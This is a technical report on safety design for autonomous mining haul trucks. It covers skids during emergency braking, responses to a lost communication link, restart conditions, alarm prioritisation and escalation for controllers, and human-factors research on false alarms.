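A tyre has limited grip, which braking and steering share. Suppose the road can provide 2 m/s² in total. Following a curve with a radius of 100 m at 40 km/h takes 1.2 m/s² sideways, which leaves about 1.6 m/s² for braking (the two combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle). If the truck brakes harder than that, it leaves the curve, and if the wheels lock, it cannot steer at all.

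In July 2017, an empty autonomous truck in Western Australia lost rear-wheel traction while descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h, according to the regulator's summary, reproduced by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The truck began medium braking and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid left until it stopped against a windrow, the bank of earth at the roadside. The slide lasted nine seconds, with critical braking applied for the last four.

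Medium braking took the truck from 47 to 9 km/h in about five seconds, an average of roughly 2.1 m/s². Critical braking then took four seconds to remove the last 9 km/h, an average of roughly 0.6 m/s², even with a windrow helping to slow the truck. The harder braking seems to have slowed the truck less quickly. But if the 9 km/h was measured from wheel speed, which is too low in a skid, the truck was moving faster than that and the comparison is unreliable.

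An initial investigation blamed overwatering, and engineers found that the truck had "operated as designed". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reply that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response. The ramp also left little margin, with a slope of 7 degrees, or a grade of about 12%. The 2026 code treats 10% as the generally accepted maximum for a sustained grade, and anything steeper needs a formal risk assessment.

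Other slides in the same records were similar. In February 2016, a truck slid on a freshly watered road, then returned to its lane and stayed there for about 45 m. When it crossed the lane edge again, this triggered a stop, and the truck slid another 20 m under heavy braking, stopping 4 m outside the lane. In May 2018, a truck turned sideways on a wet ramp and rolled onto its side when it reached dry ground, so even regaining grip can be dangerous.

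On 16 March 2019, an empty truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction in heavy rain, slid into the path of a loaded truck and collided with it. Nobody was hurt. ATN, a transport magazine, quotes the state regulator at the time, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), as saying that the empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h at impact and the loaded one at 27 km/h. According to BHP's account in *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*, both trucks lost traction. DMIRS did not say how hard either truck braked, but braking, if there was any, did not keep the empty truck in its lane.

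BHP told the regulator, DMIRS, that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather arrived suddenly. The important decision was therefore how fast to run the trucks before the slide. DMIRS issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls until it finished its investigation.

Some of the clearest evidence against automatic stops comes from a single week in Canada. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2024) covers 26 February to 3 March and lists seven cases of autonomous trucks out of control. In three of them, the truck's own response to a fault or a detection came before the slide:

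- A truck lost communications, braked and skidded down a ramp.
- Snow caused a "Detected by Laser" fault on another truck, which braked and slid about 60 m.
- A third truck braked after the same kind of fault, slid about 185 m and stopped in the opposite lane.

The summary gives no speeds, but a truck that slides 185 m from 40 km/h slows at an average of 0.33 m/s², a sixth of the dry-road figure used above. In the snow case there was probably no obstacle, so the false detection created the hazard. Three crewed vehicles also slid or lost traction that week, which suggests the roads would have been difficult for anyone.

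### Why stopping is still the best default

These cases are a stronger argument against braking hard on slippery roads than against stopping. If a truck has lost track of its position or of what is in front of it, driving on can only make it more dangerous. Every alternative to stopping depends on knowing that some other part of the system still works.

Incident records also make stopping look worse than it is, because a stop that works is rarely recorded as an incident. A few successful stops appear as near misses, including three between December 2014 and January 2018 in which autonomous trucks braked for light vehicles that had crossed their path and missed them by roughly 4 to 10 m. In March 2016, however, a truck braked for a water cart on a ramp, its wheels locked and the two collided. Nobody has published how many automatic stops take place, so the share that end in a slide is unknown.

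A better rule would be to stop as gently as the clear distance allows. If the illustrative truck has 100 m of clear, flat road, it needs to decelerate at only 0.7 m/s² after its one-second delay, which is possible even on the wet road. If the obstacle is 50 m away, it needs 1.6 m/s², which is not possible on the wet road, and the truck could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling more slowly. A truck whose forward sensors have just failed can't measure the clear distance, but it can use the last good scan, which is a second or so old.

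Applying this rule requires an estimate of grip, which the trucks in these incidents apparently lacked. ISO's 2017 text requires the control system to be able to brake while maintaining safe operation, including under adverse conditions, but only within the machine's specified operating environment. If an overwatered ramp lies outside that environment, a truck can slide off it and still have operated as designed.

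### Keeping trucks from sliding

Most of the useful measures come before the fault. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Overwatering of roads leads to vehicle incidents* (2018) warns that hard braking on a wet road can easily make a vehicle lose control. Under the 2026 Western Australian code, water cart operators should spray in patches and avoid heavy watering on slopes, at junctions and wherever vehicles brake, and roads should have a cross slope of 3% to 4% so that water runs off. RSHQ recommends gravel or crushed stone, which grips well both wet and dry.

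The next measure is limiting speed. Earthmovers Magazine reports that the New South Wales regulator, concerned about a growing number of lost-traction incidents, recommended speed limiters, speed monitoring and alarms. Limiting an autonomous fleet's speed is easy once someone knows that the road is slippery, but at Jimblebar the restriction came after the rain. Rain gauges could trigger a speed limit automatically, and so could the first truck to detect its wheels slipping, which would protect the trucks behind it. Both would sometimes slow the fleet unnecessarily, but an unnecessary speed limit is much safer than an unnecessary emergency stop.

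The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety says the spacing between trucks must exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst-braking vehicle, fully loaded, at full speed, on a slippery downhill road. In the code's example, a truck at 40 km/h with two seconds of combined delay travels 22.2 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 27.8 m of a 50 m gap. The truck needs 31 m to brake even on a dry road, so it would hit an obstacle at the end of the gap.

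Official guidance has improved since the Jimblebar collision. Mining Technology pointed out at the time that the 2015 code covered heavy rain only in a general remark about suspending operations in adverse weather. The 2026 code lists overwatering, emergency braking and loss of control among the risks of an autonomous fleet. Mines should also have written procedures for heavy rain under the new code, covering when to slow or stop vehicles and how to inspect and reopen roads afterwards.

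### When the radio link fails

A truck that loses its radio link still has its map, its own sensors and its last instructions. However, it no longer receives the positions of crewed vehicles or changes to its permission, and it cannot be stopped remotely. The Department of Mines and Petroleum expects an autonomous mine to be at least as safe as a crewed one even when communications fail.

How quickly a truck must respond to a lost connection depends on the design. A truck steered by a central server has to stop almost at once. A truck with route permission can finish its section, because the other autonomous trucks will stay out of it. The danger comes from crewed vehicles, such as graders. If one enters the section, the truck will not receive the order to slow down and has to detect the vehicle with only its own lidar and radar.

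If the truck waits three seconds for a heartbeat before it treats the link as lost (an illustrative timeout), it covers 33 m at 40 km/h before it reacts. On the dry road it stops 75 m from where it received the last message, and on the wet road 106 m. If a light vehicle were approaching at the same speed, the gap between them would shrink by 67 m before the truck began to respond.

A shorter timeout would cause more needless stops, and the skid in British Columbia shows that stopping can be risky. Splitting the response into stages makes the choice of timeout less critical. The truck could slow gently after the first few missed messages, make a normal stop if messages still didn't arrive, and brake hard only if its own sensors detected something close. It would already be moving more slowly by the time it needed to stop, and a brief dropout would delay it by a few seconds.

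The control system also has to decide what to do when a vehicle loses its communication link. The cautious choice is to keep a safety bubble around the vehicle's last known position and hold the trucks nearby. The system did this in the 2019 near miss in which two stopped trucks drove off as workers went to board them. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains that the two trucks still had their own links and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, its bubble disappeared. The software then treated the road as clear and the trucks resumed their last command, although only the vehicle's record had changed.

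### The Christmas Creek collision

On 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed slowly into a parked one. Its rear corner struck the parked truck's cab, according to press reports cited in AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. Both trucks were driverless and nobody was hurt.

*Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019) quotes Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines: "This was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system." According to a newspaper account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite, the truck was reversing when it lost its Wi-Fi link and stopped. When coverage returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that there does appear to have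 been a failure of some kind, involving a communications error between the truck and the control room, and that the consequences could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. ISO's 2017 definition covers the machine and its supporting infrastructure, such as a communications network. By that definition, the autonomous system failed if the dropout contributed to the collision. Gaines may have meant only the equipment on the truck.

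By this account, the truck stopped when the link failed and moved only after the link came back, so the dropout alone does not explain the collision. Neither version includes the reason it moved. The truck may have resumed an old command to reverse, its lidar may have lost the parked truck at close range, or a person may have cleared the detection by mistake. Each cause would need a different repair, but in all three cases the failure came at the restart, after the truck had stopped as it should.

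### When a truck may restart by itself

An automatic restart makes sense when a truck has stopped for an ordinary reason, such as a grader crossing its path, and the reason has gone. If a person had to release every such stop, the fleet would spend much of its time waiting. The incidents above suggest the conditions that the truck and the control system should check first:

- The system knows why the truck stopped and has positive evidence that the cause has gone. A message placing the grader on another road is evidence, but silence from the grader is not.
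- The link has been steady for a set time, and every vehicle last known to be nearby is reporting its position again.
- The old command has expired. The truck has received a new assignment and a new permission, based on the current map.
- Working sensors cover the direction of travel, including behind the truck if it is about to reverse, and they show a clear path.
- The truck is inside its lane and did not slide when it stopped.
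- Nobody is on the way to the truck or working beside it.

The truck should then sound its horn and wait. Under the 2026 code, drivers of crewed machines should leave five seconds between the horn and the first movement, and a person beside a driverless truck needs at least as long.

If any condition fails, the truck should stay suspended until a person releases it. The same applies after someone uses the fleet-wide or remote stop, for which ISO's 2017 text requires an operator to act before any machine moves. A truck that has slid should also wait for a person to release it, since the road is probably still slippery and the next truck may be about to use it.

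A person's approval should not be enough by itself to restart a truck after a fault. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate situation awareness among the risks of autonomous mining, and a controller in a distant city may have less information about what is behind the truck than its lidar provides. The truck should stay still when the evidence that it can move safely is incomplete. The department's reporting rules also put this risk first, since a mine has to report a truck that starts moving without the all-clear but not one that fails to start.

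## Which faults should reach a person, and how should they escalate?

A truck that has slowed, stopped or switched to a backup sensor may still need a person to, for example, keep other vehicles away or send a technician. But if controllers get a message about every fault, they can easily miss the few that need action. Chemical plants and refineries have worked on this problem for decades, and mines can use most of their method but should be careful about applying their numbers.

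### When a message is an alarm

The International Society of Automation (ISA) defines an alarm in *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A fault therefore meets this definition only if a person needs to act on it and delay would make the outcome worse.

If a truck has stopped for a passing grader and will restart by itself, nobody needs to act, so the system should only log the event. A lidar that has needed three restarts this week should go on the maintainers' list as a notification, because a technician can look at it tomorrow. A truck stranded across a junction should raise an alarm, because someone has to redirect the traffic now. The Northparkes mine reduced the number of fault messages it showed to loader operators because many, according to Burgess-Limerick and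 colleagues, were relevant only to engineers during commissioning.

Three documents set out how to apply the test:

- ISA-18.2, the American standard. The current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016).
- IEC 62682, the international standard, which builds on ISA's. The second edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is due to stay unchanged until 2027.
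- EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), it has new material on remote sites, which is useful to mines with controllers in a distant city.

### Benchmarks from process plants

The Institution of Chemical Engineers has collected the main benchmarks from all three in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

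| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for 24 hours, for example) | Under 5 | Over 20 |
| Split by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from the target |

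An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long an operator needs to deal with one. The IChemE Safety Centre expects it to take about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) puts the average lower, at about one minute per alarm, but *Chemical Engineering*, a trade magazine, warns that people can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and if the alarms are simple.

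These figures are for large process plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. EEMUA takes a similar view of its guide, which trainers have also used in rail and transport. The definition of an alarm and the method for choosing alarms also apply to mines, because both depend on what a person can do in the time available.

The target rate applies less well to mines. A plant operator looks after one connected process, in which correcting one fault may clear several alarms. A mine controller looks after many separate trucks, so alarms increase with fleet size. The trucks also move, so each alarm takes extra time to locate. However, some truck alarms need only one radio call, which takes far less than ten minutes.

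A mine could set its own target by timing how long controllers take to handle alarms. If each alarm takes three minutes on average, and the mine wants controllers to spend no more than 30% of their time on alarms, the limit is one alarm every ten minutes, the same as the process target. If the average were 90 seconds, the limit would be two every ten minutes.

### The load from 25 trucks

Suppose each of 25 trucks sends the controller two messages an hour, an invented figure that sounds modest.

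25 × 2 = 50 messages an hour, or 8.3 every ten minutes

This is about eight times the process target. At one minute each, the messages would take up more than eight of every ten minutes, leaving less than two for changing assignments, answering the radio and everything else.

The average is still below the threshold for a flood, but messages don't arrive evenly. If they came at random, about 22% of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten messages, while the process target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood. Real faults probably cluster more than random ones would, since rain, dust or a failed radio mast affects many trucks at once.

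To meet the process target, the whole fleet could send only six alarms an hour, or one from each truck about every four hours. The other 44 messages an hour would have to go to the log, to someone else or to an automatic response. In the earlier residual-test example, a single test on a single sensor produced about one false trigger an hour, which would use up about one of the six alarms.

### Rationalisation, step by step

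Engineers call the process of deciding which messages should be alarms rationalisation. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends doing it as a team with a facilitator and experts from several disciplines, and asking the operators for their views. At a mine, the team would need at least a controller, a maintainer, someone from the field crew and an engineer who knows the truck's software. They go through the possible messages one at a time. For a truck that has lost one of two forward lidars, they might reason as follows:

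1. **Cause.** The lidar has stopped sending data. The team checks whether the same cause would trigger other messages. If a failed power supply also shut down a radar, the controller should get one alarm about the power supply.
2. **Consequence.** The team asks what would happen if nobody responded. The truck can keep working on the other lidar, but if that one failed too, it would have to stop without a lidar view of the road ahead.
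3. **Required action.** The controller sends the truck to the workshop after its current trip. If the team cannot name an action, the message is not an alarm.
4. **Time available.** The trip has about 20 minutes left, and changing the assignment takes two. If people needed longer to act than the fault allowed, the truck would need an automatic response instead.
5. **Priority.** The consequence is moderate and there is plenty of time, so the priority is low.

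The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Almost any sensor fault could kill someone if everything else failed, so a team that considers only the worst case will make every alarm high priority. In a university thesis, Hills compared companies' alarm data with the standards and found that the companies assigned high priority five to six times as often as the benchmark. With 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, the benchmark gives about four high-priority alarms. At the rates Hills found, about 20 would be high priority, and the label would no longer help the controller choose what to do first.

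Before changing the system, the team can apply the new rules to last month's log and count how many alarms the controller would have received. This is an easy way to check the alarm load, but rare faults may not appear in a month of data, so the team should not delete an alarm just because it didn't go off in that month.

### Ranking six faults

EEMUA describes several ways to set priorities using the severity of the consequence and the time before it happens. The table applies these two criteria to six faults on a road shared with crewed vehicles. It assumes the truck has already made whatever automatic response it can. The times are illustrative, and a mine would have to set its own.

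| Fault | If nobody acts | What the person does | Time available | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to stop on command | The truck may hit anyone in its path | Stops the zone and warns people by radio | Seconds | High |
| Uncommanded movement | The truck may hit someone beside it or boarding it | Stops and suspends the truck, and clears people away | Seconds | High |
| Position disagreement | Traffic may meet a truck that is not where the map shows it | Closes the road and has someone find the truck | 3 minutes | Medium |
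| Loss of radio | Crewed vehicles may approach a truck that no longer receives their positions | Keeps vehicles away and sends a field crew | 5 minutes | Medium |
| Loss of one redundant lidar | Another failure would leave no lidar covering that direction | Sends the truck to the workshop after this trip | 20 minutes | Low |
| Dusty lens | The sensor's range falls and the truck has to slow down | Cleans the lens at the next stop | 1 hour | None (notification to the field crew) |

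Failure to stop ranks above uncommanded movement because the control room's usual remedy, stopping the machine, has already failed. Western Australia's 2015 code and the NSW Resources Regulator's 2020 guideline listed both faults as reportable, though both states have since replaced the laws behind those lists.

Alarms give the least protection against the two high-priority faults. If a truck starts to move as someone climbs the ladder, the controller will probably read the alarm too late to help. The truck's brakes and the rules for approaching it have to protect that person, while the alarm helps the controller protect everyone else. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls against collisions involving autonomous equipment, none of which is a controller's response to an alarm: mine design, separation, proximity detection and collision avoidance, suitable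 autonomous systems, and effective energy isolation.

The lower rankings are sensible for single faults, but those faults can be dangerous in combination. A truck with one dead lidar and dust on the other has only the two least urgent faults in the table, yet it may detect almost nothing ahead. The system therefore needs a separate alarm based on how much of the road the working sensors can cover.

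Dust can also become urgent because it stops production. At Northparkes, it built up on the loaders' cameras and scanners until the automation failed. While the designers looked into on-board cleaning, the crews devised their own way to dump water on the sensors, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe.

### An escalation ladder

An alarm escalates when the first person doesn't respond, perhaps because they are on the radio, dealing with another truck or out of the room. The escalation timers should be set by counting back from when the fault's consequence would occur.

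For the position disagreement in the table, suppose the mine's risk assessment allows three minutes with nobody in charge. Stopping the zone takes up to one minute, because trucks finish the road sections they already have permission to use, so the stop has to begin by the two-minute mark. If a second person needs one minute to respond, the alarm has to reach them by the one-minute mark.

1. **At once.** The truck stops, using the sensors that still work. The traffic control system closes its section and the neighbouring ones to other autonomous trucks, and warns the drivers of crewed vehicles nearby.
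2. **Within a few seconds.** The controller gets an alarm with the truck's number, its last reliable position and the action required.
3. **After one minute without acknowledgement.** The alarm sounds again, more urgently, and also goes to a second person who has the authority to act.
4. **After two minutes without acknowledgement from either.** The traffic control system stops granting new sections in that part of the mine, and drivers of crewed vehicles there get an instruction to stop.
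5. **By three minutes.** The autonomous trucks in the zone are standing at the ends of their sections.

The last two steps avoid emergency braking, but they are slow. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 2 km in three minutes, so only the automatic closure in the first step protects against traffic that is already close. The later steps are there in case the closure is in the wrong place, which can happen when the system doesn't know where the truck is.

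Escalating an alarm to a second person works only if someone is available. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a study of several control rooms in which there was often nobody to relieve a controller for a break. If the controllers work in a remote operations centre, it makes sense for the second person to be at the mine. If the link between the mine and the centre broke, alarms would stop reaching the controller, whose screen might look quiet. The site needs its own heartbeat check on that link, and an alarm on site if the link fails.

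Other faults need different escalation steps. A truck that has lost its radio cannot receive a stop command, so every step has to act on the vehicles around it. If a truck fails to stop on command, the system should stop the zone immediately, because waiting for anyone to acknowledge the alarm would waste the time available. A redundant lidar that is still unrepaired at the end of the trip only needs to be assigned to the workshop automatically.

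### Acknowledging is not resolving

Operators acknowledge an alarm to confirm that they have noticed it. On a typical panel, this silences the sound and changes the light from flashing to steady, but it does not move the truck or fix the fault.

A controller can acknowledge an alarm after five seconds, take a radio call and forget about it. If escalation stops at the acknowledgement, nobody else is alerted. The system therefore needs another timer that runs until someone has dealt with the problem. In the example, the controller might have three minutes to close the road and ten to get a field crew to the truck. If the controller missed either deadline, the second person would get the alarm. The system should also show who acknowledged the alarm, so that two people don't each assume the other is handling it.

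An alarm can clear without anyone solving the problem. Mud on a radar may dry, and a loose connector may work until the next bump. For faults like these, the display should show that the condition has cleared but keep the entry open until someone has checked the truck. A cleared alarm should not release a suspended truck either.

### Ways to reduce the load

After rationalisation, some justified alarms will still repeat or arrive together. Engineers have several ways to reduce them, and each can hide something important.

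Grouping combines alarms that share a cause. If a radio mast fails and 12 trucks stop, the controller should get one alarm about the mast with a list of the trucks. But one truck in the group may have a different problem, such as sliding down a ramp, so a truck that is still moving when the rest have stopped should trigger its own alarm.

A delay holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time, so that brief dropouts don't trigger it. This also leaves less time to respond. The delay should apply only to the controller's alarm, so that the truck can start to slow at once.

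A deadband uses different limits for starting and clearing an alarm. Suppose an alarm starts when dust cuts a lidar's range below 60 m. Without a deadband, the alarm will switch on and off repeatedly if the range wavers between 59 and 61 m, which engineers call chattering. With one, the alarm clears only when the range rises above 70 m. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays on long after conditions have improved, and controllers may learn to ignore it.

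State-based suppression turns off alarms that have no meaning in the equipment's current state. For example, a truck in the workshop with its lidar removed doesn't need to report a missing lidar. But alarms can stay off when they are needed if the recorded state is wrong, such as when a truck leaves the workshop while the software still lists it as under repair. A record that no longer matched the road also led to the 2019 near miss with the two stopped trucks. It is safer to link suppression to something the system measures, so that all alarms return as soon as the truck moves.

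Shelving lets a controller hide a nuisance alarm for a limited time, such as 30 minutes while a technician drives to the truck. It also hides any new fault that triggers the same alarm during that time. The next controller may not know that the alarm is shelved, so IEC's standard has sections on shelving records and on reviewing alarms at shift change. The display should list every shelved alarm, with who shelved it, why, and how much time is left. Nobody should be able to shelve an alarm for failure to stop.

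Suppressing or shelving an alarm should hide only the message and leave the truck's automatic response working. Anything that disables the response is a bypass and needs separate authority.

During an alarm flood, the system can also temporarily hide low-priority alarms, which EEMUA calls load shedding. This gives the controller time for the urgent alarms, but a hidden one may point to their cause. For example, a low-priority warning about a radio mast's backup battery could explain why a dozen trucks are about to stop.

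### Sound, colour, wording and location

Controllers spend much of their time looking at a map or talking on the radio, so an alarm needs a sound to get their attention. Each priority should have its own sound, and messages that are not alarms should be silent.

*Human-systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction fatalities* (Burgess-Limerick) draws on evidence from collision warning systems in mine vehicles. Observers on site found frequent nuisance alarms, needless sounds from other equipment, radio conversations competing for attention, and no ranking by priority. The recommendations include using an attention-getting sound followed by a spoken instruction, and silencing the radio during an alarm.

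Spoken messages should work in a control room too, if they are short and play one at a time. Silencing the radio is riskier there than in a cab, because a call may come from the person in danger or from someone who can see the truck. Lowering the volume of routine channels and leaving the emergency channel unchanged would be safer.

Colour shows priority well only if the screen doesn't use the same colours for other things. If red also marks loaded trucks, a red alarm will not stand out. About one man in twelve has some form of colour blindness, so each priority should also have its own shape or label.

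An alarm's wording should let the controller act without looking anything up. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum post and so a weak source, gives a sensible list of what to include: the condition, the equipment affected, the action required, the priority, the time and the status. "Truck 27: position uncertain. Stopped near north ramp junction. Keep vehicles out and send field crew" covers the first three. With a fault name such as "Detected by Laser", from the British Columbia slides, the controller still has to work out whether the laser detected a vehicle or snow.

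An alarm from a truck should open a map centred on the truck, because the truck's name doesn't tell the controller where it is, as the name of a fixed refinery pump would. The map should show the road's name, the direction of travel, and any people and vehicles nearby. If the truck's position is uncertain, the map should show an area, because a precise dot would give the controller false confidence.

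A display that shows accurate positions can still mislead or distract people. In June 2019, a light tower obstructed a water cart driver's view. The driver checked the map display, misinterpreted where an autonomous truck was, and stopped 3 m from it. In December 2014, a site awareness screen between the front seats, outside the normal field of view, distracted the driver of a light vehicle, who came to rest about 4 m from a truck. Both cases, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reproduce, involved drivers, but controllers also have to match a symbol on a screen to a place in the pit.

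Some information is more useful as part of the normal display than as an alarm. At Northparkes, tele-remote operators found it hard to detect wheel spin while loading, and the spin was damaging the wheels. The designers added a sensor, and the wheels on the screen's diagram of the loader now change colour when they slip. Operators can see this without acknowledging a message.

### Logs and measures

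ISA distinguishes three ways to check an alarm system. Monitoring measures its performance, often continuously. Assessment compares those measurements and people's opinions with the targets. An audit also examines work practices, such as how staff approve changes. Even a well-designed system needs all three because it can get worse as sensors age and conditions change.

For each fault, the log should record when it began, what the truck did, when the alarm appeared, who acknowledged it, what action they took and when it ended. The truck, the radio network and the control room need synchronised clocks, or the log may show a response before its alarm. The log should also keep messages that the system grouped, delayed or suppressed, because after an incident investigators will need to know what the controller did not see.

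Average alarm rates can mislead in both directions. A 12-hour shift contains 72 ten-minute periods, so 72 alarms would meet the process target exactly, even if 40 of them arrived in one burst. If a loose connector added 200 repeats to those 72 alarms, the average would rise to 3.8 every ten minutes, which would look like a fleet-wide problem even though one repair would fix it. Hills also found that frequent alarms distorted the performance measures, and recommended finding them and repairing or removing them promptly.

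The IChemE Safety Centre's target for process plants is that the ten most frequent alarms make up less than 1% of all alarms, which makes little sense for a truck fleet. If a truck system had 40 types of alarm, the top ten would make up 25% even if every type were equally common. Ranking alarms by frequency is still a good way to choose what to repair first, especially if the mine breaks the ranking down by truck and location. If one alarm occurs on many trucks at the same bend, the cause is more likely to be the road, the radio coverage or the map than the trucks.

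Several other patterns suggest a failing system:

- Controllers acknowledge many alarms within a second or two, probably without reading them.
- One type of alarm almost never leads to an action.
- The same alarm returns to the shelf every shift.
- Alarms often reach the second person.
- People in the pit report faults by radio before the alarm appears.
- An incident occurs with no alarm in the log, although the fault should have triggered one.

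A low alarm rate can mean that the fleet is healthy, that someone has suppressed too many alarms, or that messages are not arriving. A mine can tell these apart by creating a known fault on a parked truck, for example by covering a lidar or unplugging a radio, and timing how long the alarm takes to reach the right person. Running the test at night and during shift change would also show whether the second person answers.

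## Why do people miss or ignore alarms?

An alarm can reach the right screen at the right time and still get no response. The person may not notice it, understand it or believe it, or may believe it but put off acting. These failures look alike in a log that shows only that nobody acted, but they need different remedies. A louder sound can help someone who didn't hear the alarm, but not someone who has decided it is false.

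### Four ways an alarm can fail

Around 2010, Horberry and Cooke studied a warning system in crewed vehicles at an underground gold mine in Queensland (*Collision Detection and Proximity Warning Systems for Mobile Mining Equipment*). Drivers could turn the sound down, and one operator reported that it was then inaudible through hearing protection. A driver who couldn't hear the alarm would miss it unless they happened to look at the screen.

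The system was also hard to understand. Its screen listed each nearby vehicle's code but not the vehicle's direction. The detection range varied from hundreds of metres on the surface to less than 20 m underground. A driver who read the code correctly might therefore still not know whether the other vehicle was a danger.

Disbelief in an alarm usually comes from experience. A controller who has checked the same alarm 50 times and found nothing will expect to find nothing the next time.

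A controller may also postpone responding to an alarm, accepting that a truck needs help but finishing a radio call first. This makes sense if the fault can wait, but the controller may then forget about it.

Several of these failures can contribute to one incident. In the 2019 near miss, two stopped trucks drove off as workers went to board them. The workers had not looked at the lights showing each truck's mode, and the regulator also found that people did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. According to findings reproduced by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, earlier communication problems "may have desensitised the operators to potential hazards".

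### Why disbelief can be reasonable

If dangerous faults are rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good. Suppose 25 trucks work a 12-hour shift, which gives 300 truck-hours. The other figures are also illustrative:

- A dangerous fault occurs once in 3,000 truck-hours, or 0.1 times a shift.
- The system detects 95% of these faults, which gives 0.095 real alarms a shift.
- It raises one false alarm every 20 truck-hours, or 15 a shift.

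0.095 / (0.095 + 15) = 0.0063, or about 1 in 159

A controller who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 158 times out of 159. Over ten shifts, the controller would get about 150 alarms, with a 39% chance that none was real.

Better detection would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Even if the system caught every dangerous fault, only one alarm in 151 would be real. For one in ten to be real, false alarms would have to fall from 15 a shift to less than one.

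The usual performance measures can make the system look good despite the problem. Fifteen alarms in 12 hours is about a fifth of the process-industry target, and if each truck-hour counts as one decision, the system is right about 95% of the time.

The alarms can still be worth checking. If each check takes two minutes, the controller spends a little over five hours on checks for each real fault found, which is justified if the fault could kill someone. But those hours are spread over ten shifts in short interruptions, and nearly all the interruptions turn out to be unnecessary.

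Real alarm systems can have almost the same proportion of false alarms as the invented mine. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a system in West African upper airspace that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It produced 315 alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false, so only about one in 158 was real.

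Designers often accept false alarms deliberately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach, in which a low threshold minimizes missed events. This is sensible if the only harm from a false alarm is the time spent checking it, but less so if each one also slows the person's response to the next alarm.

### Experiments on false alarms and misses

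Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. They distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, and events that the alarm misses reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a key when a gauge left its permitted range, which they had to work out from two numbers. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

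One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

When a real alarm sounded, students using the system prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for students using the perfect system. They still accepted 93% of the real alarms, so the main effect was delay, probably because they checked the gauge first. Misses, where the system failed to sound an alarm, did not slow students' responses to the alarms that did sound.

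False alarms also reduced reliance. Students who had experienced them followed the target less accurately even while the alarm was silent, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. At least one other experiment found that misses also reduce compliance, though by less.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used a more realistic task and tracked where people looked. Its 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. In quiet periods, every group detected all the failures. The table gives the results for busy periods.

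| Alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s |

Both imperfect alarms gave worse results than no alarm. The 42% result came from a group whose alarm gave only three false alarms and one miss over the whole experiment. Pilots in that group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm.

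The perfect alarm also shows roughly how long pilots put off responding. Because they knew it was reliable, disbelief can't explain why they took 4.8 seconds to respond in busy periods and only 2.2 seconds in quiet ones. They were probably finishing what they were doing.

The groups were small and each pilot had only ten failures to detect, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The eye-tracking and response-time averages probably cover different sets of failures, because pilots without an alarm took an average of 19 seconds to look at the gauges but 11.5 seconds to respond.

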